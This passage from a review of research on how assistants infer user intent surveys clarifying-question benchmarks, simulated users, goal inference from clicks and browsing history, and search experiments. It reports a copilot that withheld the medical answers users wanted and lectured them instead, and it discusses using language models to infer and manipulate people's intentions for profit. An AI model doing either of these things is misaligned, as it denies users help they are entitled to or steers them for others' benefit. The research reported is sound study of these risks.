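*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, distinguishes between details an agent could work out from the user's history and details it could learn only by asking. For example, an agent might infer from the walker's past trips that they like small guesthouses, but it would still have to ask which week they are free. By default, even the best agents obtained only 44.3% of the details that required a question.

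Training can make assistants better at asking questions. *CLEAT* (2026) trained agents to judge when a question is worth asking, and they beat the strongest alternative by 13.24 points on a travel task. The agents also improved on tests they had not trained on. The way developers train models is therefore probably much of the reason for the low scores, and a developer who wanted an assistant to ask more could probably train one to do so.

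### How the questions differ from real requests

GPT-5 scored 13.73% on InteractComp, but the benchmark excludes requests that a model can handle by guessing, which may be most requests. Deng and colleagues revised any question that at least two of three models, including GPT-5, could answer without asking, and checked by hand that the first five pages of Google results didn't answer the questions. These checks are sensible in a test of whether models ask, but they mean the score doesn't show that GPT-5 misreads 86% of what people ask it.

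Tao and colleagues also removed 78 of their 314 candidate questions, most often because the user's factual error was obvious without a search. They removed others because a model could solve them without asking and they had another weakness, such as an answer that models already knew. DiscoBench also includes unambiguous steps, so it penalises needless questions, but only lightly. In the football task, where two of the four steps are ambiguous, a model that asked at every step could get an F1 of 67%, which is higher than the ten models' average with the hint.

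The share of an assistant's questions that are needed depends heavily on how many requests are ambiguous. Suppose an assistant asks a question in response to 60% of ambiguous requests and 5% of clear ones. If half of all requests are ambiguous, 92% of its questions are needed. If only one request in 20 is ambiguous, the figure falls to 39%, and most of its questions are a nuisance. A developer whose users mostly make clear requests might reasonably train an assistant to ask less, and that assistant would do badly on these benchmarks.

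Real users may also be unable to answer. In DiscoBench, the user always has a clue that resolves the ambiguity and gives it whenever the assistant asks the right question. The walker who has never thought about snow has no such clue. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of incomplete requests, is even more generous, because it treats any relevant question as if it had obtained everything that was missing. If an agent asks for something it needs, *AM-Bench* replaces its result with the average from three runs in which it had the full request from the start.

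### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user's behaviour has little effect on whether a model asks its first question, because the model decides that before it gets a reply. The user's behaviour has much more effect on how useful asking appears.

The largest comparison of simulated users with people comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

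Simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. They tended to give their details all at once, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return. They were also more polite and complained less when things went wrong. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Zhou and colleagues combined several such comparisons into an index that scored how closely simulated users resembled people, from 0 to 100. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Instructing one model to behave more like the people in the study lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

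The official scoring also differed from people's judgments. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it counted as successes. Checking a result against a fixed goal can therefore miss what the person cared about, even when the researchers wrote the goal.

Simulated users can make agents look better or worse than they are. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which simulated users trained on real users' messages made assistants look considerably worse, apparently because they were more realistic. Zhou and colleagues also got lower success rates with a model of this kind, UserLM-8B, but it resembled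 people less than most of the other simulated users did, which they attribute to its trouble following the instructions for its role. An assistant may therefore fail because a simulated user is realistically vague or because it plays its role badly.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to web searches or research, and their participants were playing a role. Among the search benchmarks, InteractComp has a simulated user who is less forthcoming than most people, since it says only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". GPT-5's score nearly doubled when that user could reply freely. DiscoBench's simulated user is probably more helpful than most people, because it never forgets the clue or ignores a question.

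Some benchmark designers ran small checks with people. Deng and colleagues gave two people the same hidden details as InteractComp's simulated user and had them answer 100 of the questions assistants had asked. Agreement among the two people and the simulated user was 0.707 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests the simulated user interprets the hidden details fairly well, but people who aren't given those details might answer differently.

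Feng and colleagues came closer to testing whether an assistant's questions help when a real person answers them. Two people answered the assistant's questions for ten of the research reports. The average score was 71.25 without questions, 76.76 with the people's replies and 78.42 with the simulated user's replies. The people's replies therefore raised the score about three-quarters as much as the simulated user's did. Ten reports are too few to estimate that proportion reliably, and the two people were answering questions about someone else's research.

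## Tests of inferring goals from clicks and browsing history

Asking people what they want takes up their time, and some can't answer. An assistant can also infer what they want from what they do. To test how well this works, researchers give a system a record of someone's actions and compare the goal it infers with one that a person recorded.

Suppose the walker searches for "best time to visit Georgia", spends four minutes on a chart of temperatures in Tbilisi, and opens a list of guesthouses in a mountain village. They set the dates to a week in June, pick the cheapest guesthouse, and open a page about Armenia in a new tab. These actions show that they mean the country rather than the US state, but a plan to walk the high paths is only one explanation. Someone who did the same things might want a cheap escape from the summer heat, or be helping a friend plan a trip. They might have spent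 four minutes on the chart because it was useful, because it was confusing, or because the phone rang. They might have opened the page about Armenia because their plans had changed or out of idle curiosity.

### Working backwards from recorded tasks

A fair test of whether models can infer goals from clicks requires browsing records whose goals are known. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (2024), Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, most of them at Google, used datasets made for training agents. People had carried out a written task, such as finding a highly rated activity in London that lasts up to an hour, while software recorded each screen and click. Agents normally learn from such data which clicks complete a given task, but the researchers asked models to infer the task from the clicks.

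They also needed a rule for deciding when two descriptions state the same goal. One description satisfies another if every reasonable way of doing the first also achieves the second. "Buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", but not the other way round. Two descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and partly match if only one does.

Two specialists in language processing then wrote down the goals they inferred from 50 web trails and 50 phone trails. The table compares their results with those of two models from 2024.

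| Comparison | Web | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' goals matched the recorded goal | 80% | 76% |
| The two specialists' goals matched each other | 81% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the recorded goal | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 matched the recorded goal | 44% | 59% |

On the phone trails, the specialists agreed with each other much more often than with the recorded goal, so two labellers can agree and both be wrong. Most of these mismatches were partial. For example, one task was to turn on the WiFi, but it was already on, so the trail didn't show what the person wanted. The specialists inferred that the goal was to see the WiFi settings.

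In one web trail, the recorded task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only truck with those wheels was also the cheapest listed, and both specialists wrote that the person wanted the cheapest truck. They could easily make the same mistake about the walker, whose guesthouse might be both the cheapest and the nearest to the path.

These disagreements make a model's score harder to interpret. If nothing in a trail shows whether the wheels or the price mattered, a model that correctly answers "wheels" has either guessed or learned what kinds of task appear in the dataset. A score well above 80% might therefore reflect familiarity with the dataset rather than a better understanding of people. The 80% figure is rough because it comes from only 50 trails.

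Berkovitch and colleagues also excluded trails that didn't achieve the recorded goal, and web trails whose screenshots were faulty or didn't mark what the person had clicked. In all, they rejected about 5% of the web examples and 17% of the phone examples. Excluding failed trails makes scoring fairer, because those trails may lack clues to the goal. A walker who never finds a page about snow, for example, leaves no click on one. But the exclusion also leaves out people whose searches fail, who may need an assistant most.

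### Inferring goals on the user's own device

Sending screenshots to a large model on a company's server is slow and exposes private information. In *Small Models, Big Results* (2025), Cohen, Halpern and colleagues at Google therefore tried to infer goals with models small enough to run on a phone or in a browser. Small models did poorly when given a whole trail at once, so the team split the work into two stages.

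In the first stage, a small model summarises each action separately. It receives the screen and the action, along with those immediately before and after, and lists the important details on the screen and what the person did. Small models tend to add guesses about why the person did it, so Cohen and colleagues tell the model to put these in a separate field, which they then delete.

In the second stage, another small model reads all the summaries and writes a sentence describing the overall goal. The team first trained this model on recorded goals that contained facts missing from the summaries, which taught it to invent details. The team fixed this by having a large model delete those facts from the training goals.

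A method called BiFact scores a predicted goal by using a language model to break both the predicted and the recorded goal into separate facts. Precision is the share of predicted facts that are in the recorded goal, and recall is the share of recorded facts that are in the prediction. F1 combines the two, as it did for DiscoBench.

Suppose the walker wants a guesthouse in Georgia in June near the high paths, and the model predicts a guesthouse in Georgia in June at the lowest price. Each description has four facts, and three of them match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. The prediction misses the purpose of the trip, but BiFact weights all facts equally, so this lowers the score no more than getting the month wrong would.

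The table shows the F1 scores. The small model is Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B.

| Method | Web | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, reasoning step by step | 0.659 | 0.594 |
| Small model, trained on whole trails | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Small model, two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reasoning step by step | 0.730 | 0.634 |

The two-stage method clearly helped the small model on web trails. That model's lead over the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro is less certain, because scoring the same predictions again can change F1 by about 0.016. When experts rewrote the goals for 100 phone trails to remove errors, Gemini scored slightly higher, at 0.724 to the small model's 0.701.

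Cohen and colleagues suggest that human agreement of 80% on the web and 76% on phones is a practical upper limit for this task. They describe these figures as how often people matched each other, but in Berkovitch and colleagues' results the figures are how often people matched the recorded goal. The figures are also percentages of whole goals matched, so the small model's F1 of 0.752 doesn't mean it is nearly as good as a person. A model could reach that score by getting about three-quarters of the facts right in every goal without getting any whole goal right.

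### When to look in someone's history

A single trail may not show which of several goals a person has, but their past behaviour might. Google Research's post on the two-stage method, *Small models, big results*, gives the example of someone who searched for music festivals across Europe and is now looking at flights to London. An assistant could offer to find festivals in London on the travel dates. This would be useful if the person still wants to go to a festival, but not if they are travelling for another reason, such as a funeral.

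In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide when to consult a person's history. The history is a library of the person's earlier actions, each labelled with its intent and a short explanation of how the action showed that intent. For a new action, the model either infers the intent immediately or writes some possible explanations and retrieves past records with similar ones. Matching explanations is meant to find cases with the same purpose, not just the same topic.

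The test datasets contain highlighted passages, lines from scripted dialogue and posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, rather than web clicks. For the highlighting dataset, 23 readers marked parts of English articles. A reader who highlighted a technical term might have wanted a definition, a comparison or the history of the idea. In the dialogue, the "user history" belongs to fictional characters.

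The table shows how often IntPro, with the model Qwen3-4B, chose the right intent when Liu and colleagues forced it to ignore the history, forced it to use the history, or let it decide which to do.

| Dataset | Never uses history | Always uses history | Chooses | How often it chose history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 48.7% | 45.4% | 51.5% | 12% |
| Dialogue | 67.3% | 66.9% | 69.7% | 20% |
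| Weibo posts | 75.5% | 77.2% | 79.6% | 45% |

Always using history made IntPro's results worse on two of the three datasets. In one case, a reader highlighted a term and wanted a definition. IntPro would have got this right without history, but it retrieved a record about a nearly identical term, "cyber kill chain", and concluded that the reader wanted historical background. In another case, though, four earlier compliments by the same character helped it recognise that "You are really good" was sincere.

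IntPro also beat a version that had the same training but no reward for choosing well. That version scored 47.8%, 66.9% and 76.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training on these datasets, scored 40.2%, 46.1% and 67.7% with retrieved history. If IntPro had always made the better choice about using history, it would have scored about 6 or 7 points higher on each dataset.

### Habits and past visits

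The *PERSONATRAIL* benchmark (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents on 2,524 requests across 317 websites. Some requests depend on a habit, such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". Others refer to a particular visit, such as "Show me the recipe I looked at last Tuesday". The agent has to work out what the person means from their messy browsing history, then find the right page on a live website.

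A language model that read a person's whole browsing history identified the right preference for 61.9% of single-site requests. Picking the most frequent click in the history worked for only 6.9%, because people mostly click on things like search buttons and cookie banners.

Yang and colleagues also built PACMEM, a memory system that stores past visits and general preferences separately. They compared it with two existing systems, AWM and ReasoningBank, which store procedures and lessons from earlier tasks. The table shows how often agents running on Gemini 3 Flash completed the whole task.

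| Memory | Habit, one site | Habit, several sites | Past visit, one site | Past visit, several sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AWM | 32.1% | 0.7% | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.9% | 9.2% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| PACMEM | 60.0% | 22.6% | 68.7% | 52.8% |

The comparison favors PACMEM, since the other two systems weren't designed to remember people's tastes. But all the systems did worse as the history grew. On requests about a past visit to one site, AWM's success rate with the model Qwen3.6-27B fell from 34% with the shortest histories to 4% with the longest.

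An agent can also do what a request literally asks while missing the preference behind it. Without history, GPT-5.4-mini completed the stated part of 80% of the single-site habit requests, but it applied the person's preference in only about 8% and completed none in full.

Language models created PersonaTrail's 200 user profiles, and an AI agent browsed real websites on their behalf. The resulting sessions resemble those of real online shoppers in some ways. For example, 73% return to a page already seen, compared with 71% of real sessions. But Yang and colleagues kept only trails in which the preference was visible, so the benchmark can't show how agents handle a preference that leaves no trace. It also can't show whether time on a page is useful evidence, because the pauses between actions were set at random, from 3 to 15 seconds.

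### Goals that people stated themselves

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 90 real phone users over two months in 2024. When they switched apps, they wrote a short statement of what they were trying to do. Only 13,149 of the benchmark's 72,511 intentions come from these people. Language models generated the other 59,362 (82%), and an AI agent carried them out on simulated phones. Yan and colleagues used the generated data only for training and tested their models on real data.

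After training, two small models divided every test trail correctly into separate goals, but their descriptions of those goals were much less accurate. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.50, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, without this training, scored 0.32. Most low scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details, much like the specialists' mistakes on phone trails.

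Helping someone by predicting what they will want next is harder. The best complete system, which inferred a person's past goals, predicted the next one and tried to carry it out, succeeded 22.7% of the time. When Yan and colleagues replaced the prediction with the person's real next goal, success rose to 47.6%. Wrong predictions therefore lowered the success rate by about 25 percentage points, but the system still failed at more than half of the tasks when given the real goal.

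### When the history is out of date

The main objection to using history is that an assistant may act on goals a person has abandoned. A record of someone's favourite genre may help them find a book, but a month of reading about Georgia could mislead an assistant after the walker has chosen Armenia. Selective retrieval is meant to limit this problem by using the history only when the current evidence is not enough. If the walker types "guesthouses in Armenia", the assistant doesn't need to retrieve the earlier reading about Georgia.

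IntPro's results support part of this reply, since they show that choosing when to use history works better than always using it. But its training rewards the model for using history on difficult cases, whether or not the history is out of date. During training, the model attempts each case eight times. The reward favors retrieval when

p_ret − p_dir > α − 0.5

where p_ret is the probability of a correct answer with history, p_dir is the probability without it, and α is the share of the eight attempts that succeeded. If six attempts succeed, α is 0.75, and history has to improve the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. If only two succeed, the reward favors using history even if it reduces that chance by 20 points.

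This could go wrong if the walker types only "guesthouses in June" after switching to Armenia. Because the message doesn't name a country, the model would probably treat the query as difficult and consult the history, which is mostly about Georgia. Selective retrieval would then fail by bringing back the old goal when it should be ignored. The dates on past records might help, but only if the system learns that a recent change can outweigh a long habit.

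None of these tests measures whether a system drops an abandoned goal. Liu and colleagues tested only fixed histories. Yang and colleagues gave each invented person one preference of each kind, such as a favourite genre, and did not let it change. The datasets Google used contain one task at a time, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real people change their goals as they go.

*Act2Intention* comes closest to testing changes of plan, because its trails contain successive goals, such as finding a restaurant and then booking a taxi. But moving on to a new task is different from revising a plan. The phone users stated their intentions when they switched apps, so a walker who changed destination from Georgia to Armenia while using the same browser might never have had a chance to record the change.

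Yang and colleagues suggest changing a person's preference halfway through a generated history. A good test would also include temporary exceptions, such as a search on behalf of a friend. An assistant should forget Georgia if the walker has lost interest in it, but not just because they spent one evening planning a friend's trip to Armenia.

### What browsing traces reveal about identity

The browsing records that help an assistant infer a person's goal can also reveal who that person is. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026), Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues trained models to identify people from short bursts of browsing. The data covered 2,140 people in October 2018 and included the domains they visited, but not the individual pages or their contents. The best model identified the right person 89.8% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for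 random guessing.

The result shows that removing names from a browsing record may not make it anonymous, but 89.8% probably overestimates the risk from browsing behaviour alone. The model also received demographic information about each person. Elsaghbini and colleagues describe the figure as an upper bound because they split the sessions at random, so the model could train on one session and be tested on another from around the same time. A session ended after a gap of only two seconds, so some of what the model recognised may have been files that a page loads automatically rather than choices the person made.

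They suggest that grouping sites into categories, making times less precise or removing rare sites could make people harder to identify, but they didn't test these measures. All three could also remove evidence of intent. If a record contains only "travel", an assistant can't distinguish Georgia from Armenia, and a small site about Caucasian trails might be the best clue to both the walker's goal and their identity.

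Processing the record on the person's device partly avoids this trade-off. Google's small models are designed for this, and the Firefox search assistant described earlier already works this way. But the privacy benefit depends on what happens to the inferred goal. A phone could keep every screenshot private and still send a company the sentence "wants a week's walking in Georgia in June", which is more useful to an advertiser than the screenshots.

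### Selling and steering intentions

In *Beware the Intention Economy*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024), two researchers at the University of Cambridge, argue that companies are exploring ways to use language models to infer, forecast and ultimately manipulate people's plans. They define the intention economy as "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'" (quoted in Fast Company Middle East). Companies already sell people's attention, and Chaudhary expects them to sell predictions of what people will want next, perhaps before people fully know it themselves.

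The paper's evidence comes from a close reading of technical and critical literature, without an experiment or an audit of companies' sales. This evidence can show that researchers are developing the methods, but not that a market in inferred intentions exists. Penn told the University of Cambridge that "unless regulated", the intention economy will treat people's motivations as a currency. According to SciTechDaily, Penn also thinks these developments are not necessarily bad, though they could be destructive.

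Google's research gives the forecast some support. Berkovitch and colleagues list advertising among the uses for identifying people's goals, alongside personalised agents and better search results. That shows a commercial interest in the method, but not that Google sells goals inferred this way. The studies of IntPro, PersonaTrail and *Act2Intention* also don't test whether inferred goals can be used to steer people.

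The low scores in these tests are only a partial reason to doubt the forecast. An assistant that is right half the time shouldn't book a guesthouse, but an advertiser could make money with the same accuracy, because showing the wrong advertisement costs very little. The walker would suffer most from a mistake, for example if a month of offers for city breaks in Tbilisi persuaded them to give up on going to the mountains.

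## Experiments on how answers and clarifying questions affect searchers

A benchmark can show that an assistant guessed the wrong goal, but not how that affects the person reading the answer. To measure this effect, researchers randomly assign people to different searches or assistants and compare what they believe or choose afterwards.

### Queries that lean towards an answer

Suppose the walker already favors June and searches for "why June is great for hiking in Georgia". A system that matches those words closely will find pages by people who enjoyed June there, and the walker will become more confident in a plan they should have questioned. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) describes this pattern. People phrase queries in line with what they already believe and the system returns evidence that fits the phrasing, so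 they keep a belief that the search might have changed. Leung and Urminsky tested the narrow search effect in 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote search terms to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way. The direction tended to match the person's beliefs, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24.

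To measure how one-sided queries affect beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The groups should therefore have started with similar beliefs. After searching, their beliefs differed by 1.39 standard deviations on nuclear energy, a very large gap, and by 0.29 on crime rates, the smallest gap among the six topics. When the researchers secretly showed everyone the same results on the caffeine topic, regardless of phrase, the gap disappeared, so the difference came from the results people read and not from the phrase itself.

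The effect can also extend to decisions. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for the health benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for the risks.

AI chatbots produced a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT-3.5's answer to one of two opposite queries. The two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation afterward, even though the answers mentioned the other side. ChatGPT-3.5 is now a very old model. Leung and Urminsky also saw an AI version of Bing sensibly rewrite "nuclear energy is good" as "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. But Bing didn't do this consistently, and the effect also appeared when people used it for queries about caffeine.

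The largest of these effects come from studies in which the researchers had everyone use a one-sided query. When people searched for caffeine in their own words, each extra point of belief before the search went with 0.64 extra points afterwards. For people who had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", the figure was 0.55. Leung and Urminsky estimate that the direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%.

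### What happens when the results are broader

Asking searchers to correct for the problem themselves didn't work very well. A second search made no difference, but asking people to imagine the opposite search before they began cut the gap between the two caffeine groups roughly in half, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Changing the results was more promising. In one study, 793 people each asked a chatbot their own question about age and mental ability. Half used a version instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and half used a version instructed to cover several perspectives. Both versions kept their answers to about 250 words. People who read the broad answers viewed ageing 0.58 points more positively than the other group, and rated their answers about as useful and relevant as the other group rated theirs.

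This shows that a broader answer changes beliefs, but not that it makes them more accurate. The researchers didn't compare anyone's final view with a correct one, and a correct rating of an ageing mind would be hard to define.

### Is a narrow answer a misreading?

Someone who asks for the health risks of caffeine appears to want only the risks. They may already know the benefits, or a doctor may have told them to cut down. An assistant that adds a paragraph on alertness treats the question as if it should have been broader. Leung and Urminsky partly accept this objection. They acknowledge that a person who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours gains nothing from learning its height, and that broader results may expose some people to more misinformation where it is common.

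On the other hand, intent includes the purpose behind the words, and few people seem to search just to have their views confirmed. In the four studies for which Leung and Urminsky report motives, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had written their query to confirm a belief. Excluding them barely changed the results. Leung told Scientific American that people "are able to bring in different perspectives when they're exposed to them".

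People rated broad results as useful as narrow ones, but those ratings don't settle this, because people can't easily mark an answer down for what it leaves out. In another study, 674 people chose a food or drink they were unsure about, and the search engine secretly showed them results about either its benefits or its risks. Both groups rated the results about equally useful and relevant. People's reports of their motives are also weak evidence, since few people like to admit that they were looking for agreement.

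Hal Weitzman, who interviewed Urminsky for Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?*, asked whether people want a search tool to agree with them or are open to having their minds changed. The walker has no particular wish for either and wants to know whether they can get over the pass. A one-sided answer serves them well if they asked for the case for June to persuade a reluctant friend, but if they are about to book, an assistant that gives the same answer has followed their words and misread their purpose. An assistant that can't tell which it is could answer the question as worded and add a sentence about snow. That sentence would take a few seconds to read and might save the holiday of a walker who is about to book.

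### A wrong answer at the top of the page

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked each of 261 people one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, melatonin with jet lag, or traction with low back pain. According to Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials, only melatonin helps.

One group had ordinary search results. A second also had an AI summary at the top, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer when someone asked the medical question directly. A third had both, plus a "copilot" chatbot that coached people in judging sources and declined to answer the medical question.

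| | Ordinary results | With AI summary | With AI summary and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Confidence out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Queries per person | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The summary, which gave a wrong answer, lowered the share of correct answers by almost 23 percentage points but barely changed people's confidence.

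Bink and colleagues suggest that the copilot may have offset some of the damage, because its group didn't differ significantly from the group with ordinary results. That reading is generous, since the copilot group was still nearly 14 points behind, and the gap missed significance only under the researchers' strict threshold for testing four hypotheses. The copilot group's 9-point lead over the summary group could be due to chance.

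The copilot also took up people's time. Almost everyone in that group tried it, usually before searching, and the conversations lasted about three minutes on average. Fewer than half then opened any results. Across all three groups, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% of the time for those who didn't. But people chose whether to open one, so more careful people may have been more likely both to do so and to answer correctly.

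The summary behind the 23 points addressed the right question but answered it falsely, so the figure doesn't measure the harm from misreading what people want. It also doesn't show how much harm AI summaries do in general, because most are not deliberately wrong. Some of the harm might have come from the answer appearing early, since people with a summary opened fewer results, and a correct summary might have had that effect too. Bink and colleagues had no group with a correct summary, so they can't separate the effect of a false answer from that of an early one. To measure the harm from a misread goal, they would have needed another group whose summary was true but answered a related question, such as whether traction is safe.

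The copilot comes closer to a misreading. People wanted an answer, but it gave them a lesson. One wrote, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you", and another said it had "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". Others were pleased that it had made them think. The researchers had chosen the lesson in the hope of making people better searchers, but many participants didn't share that goal.

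### Good questions and poor ones

Clarifying questions in search are usually meant to do less than the copilot's. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested how much the quality of such questions matters. In one task, people had to gather information about Bellevue, Washington. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five options. A middling one asked whether they wanted Bellevue, Nebraska. A poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

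The 89 participants clicked on an answer to 63% of the good questions, 66% of the middling ones and 26% of the poor ones. The table compares their search sessions.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction out of 5 | Relevant results found | Session time | Relevant results per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.86 | 67 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 2.17 | 69 seconds | 1.9 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 1.58 | 56 seconds | 1.7 |
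| Only good ones | 3.65 | 2.96 | 90 seconds | 2.0 |
| One after every query, at least one of them good | 3.32 | 2.47 | 109 seconds | 1.4 |

People who saw only good clarifying questions did best. They took longer but found enough more that their rate of gain, a measure from foraging theory, rose. When people got a question after every query, the rate fell below that of people who saw no questions. Poor questions lowered satisfaction, though people who saw only poor questions did no worse at finding things. No group differed significantly from the no-question group in relevant results found, so the table is better evidence of a pattern than of how large the effects are.

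Asking a good clarifying question after a poor one seems to raise people's engagement but do little for their satisfaction. In sessions that began with a poor question, people engaged with the next one 61% of the time if it was good and 12% of the time if it was also poor. Their satisfaction was 3.04 and 2.97 respectively, compared with 3.33 in sessions where both questions were good.

It is less clear how good a question has to be. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a separate large study, found that both poor and middling questions did harm, whereas people in the Bellevue study were happy with middling ones. It also found that engagement with questions depended on factors such as the quality of the search results and how difficult the task seemed, so the same question may be welcome in one search and ignored in another.

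People will answer many clarifying questions if each one brings them closer to what they're looking for. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) reports an online experiment with a product search system in which participants answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most kept answering until they reached the product, but some gave up because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant.

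But 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. The simulated users in most benchmarks don't make this mistake. Neither did the walker in the worked example about Georgia, where asking was worth 9 points. If 15% of the replies were wrong, asking would be worth 7.5 points. People are unlikely to be wrong that often about which Georgia they mean, but they might well be about how steep a path they can manage.

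Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* that features such as a question's length and sentiment helped predict whether it would satisfy people. The Bellevue researchers trained a model to decide when to show a question, and it was right 75.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for always or never showing one. However, they counted a question as worth showing if someone clicked on it, and people sometimes click on useless questions.

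### Feeling understood

Those experiments judged a question mainly by the search that followed. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how a question affects the way people read the answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York, each with a list of requirements. Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and then got a recommendation that followed those preferences.

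Two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say they would rather install it themselves, and get an otherwise suitable lock that took two weeks to arrive. The facts in the recommendation were correct, but the assistant had acted on a slightly different goal from the one the person stated. This experiment therefore tests a kind of misreading, unlike the one with the false medical summary.

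| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The clarifying questions made people more likely to accept both good and bad recommendations. People still distinguished between the two about as well, since the gap in acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because fewer people asked for changes to suit their tastes, presumably because the assistant had already learned what they liked.

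The extra mistakes got through mostly in the part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. People accepted the recommendation 60% of the time when the fault was in that part and 43% of the time when it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, compared with 39% among people who got no questions. For example, the walker might say they are free only in June, and the assistant might ask whether they prefer guesthouses or mountain huts. If they say guesthouses and it recommends one that opens in July, they may feel that the matter is settled because they have just discussed where to stay.

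Zheng and colleagues can't say whether people became less careful because the assistant had asked a question or because the answer fitted their tastes, since the two always occurred together. Either explanation is a problem for methods like REVOIR, which weigh asking a question against the chance of a later correction, because asking can reduce that chance. An assistant that asks about accommodation should therefore check the booking dates with extra care, since the person may not check them.

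In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error. The participants had a list of the requirements beside the answer, but few searchers have their own goals written out, so the result may not mean that searchers catch misreadings more easily than false facts.

### Whose goal is it?

Random assignment is the main strength of these experiments. Without it, people who used an assistant that asks questions might check less because they were more trusting to begin with. Zheng and colleagues randomly assigned who got the questions, so the questions and the tailored answers that came with them are the likely cause of the reduced checking.

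In these experiments, the researchers usually supply the goal because they couldn't mark the answers otherwise, but the person searching may not care much about it. Bink and colleagues expected their study to take seven minutes and paid participants £1. The participants knew little about the topics, with average familiarity between 1.8 and 3.1 out of 7. Someone with back pain would probably have opened more than one page about traction.

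The same thing may have happened in the smart lock experiment. In 24% of the cases where people said afterwards that they had noticed the specific mistake, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. They may have misremembered, or thought a two-week wait for an imaginary lock was acceptable.

This could bias the results in either direction. People with something at stake would check more, so the experiments may exaggerate how readily searchers accept a bad answer. But real searchers have no written brief and may be unsure of their requirements, which would make a bad answer harder to spot.

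Assigning people a task also removes the part of searching in which they work out what they want. The participants who searched for Bellevue already knew they meant the one in Washington, so a question could save them some typing but couldn't help them notice a need they had overlooked. Nobody in these studies could change their goal partway through, for example by deciding to go to Armenia instead.

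When Leung and Urminsky asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation between belief and query was 0.34, stronger than for the assigned topics. So the narrow search effect isn't just a result of assigning people uninteresting topics, although these participants were still paid to search.

In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 participants from New York or New Jersey to search a catalogue of about 4,000 events in New York City for one they would like to attend. One in 20 had a chance to win a ticket. Some participants used menus and a plain search box, some used only an AI chat, and some had both. To measure how much participants valued the event they chose, the researchers offered them a series of cash amounts in place of the ticket.

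| | Menus | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
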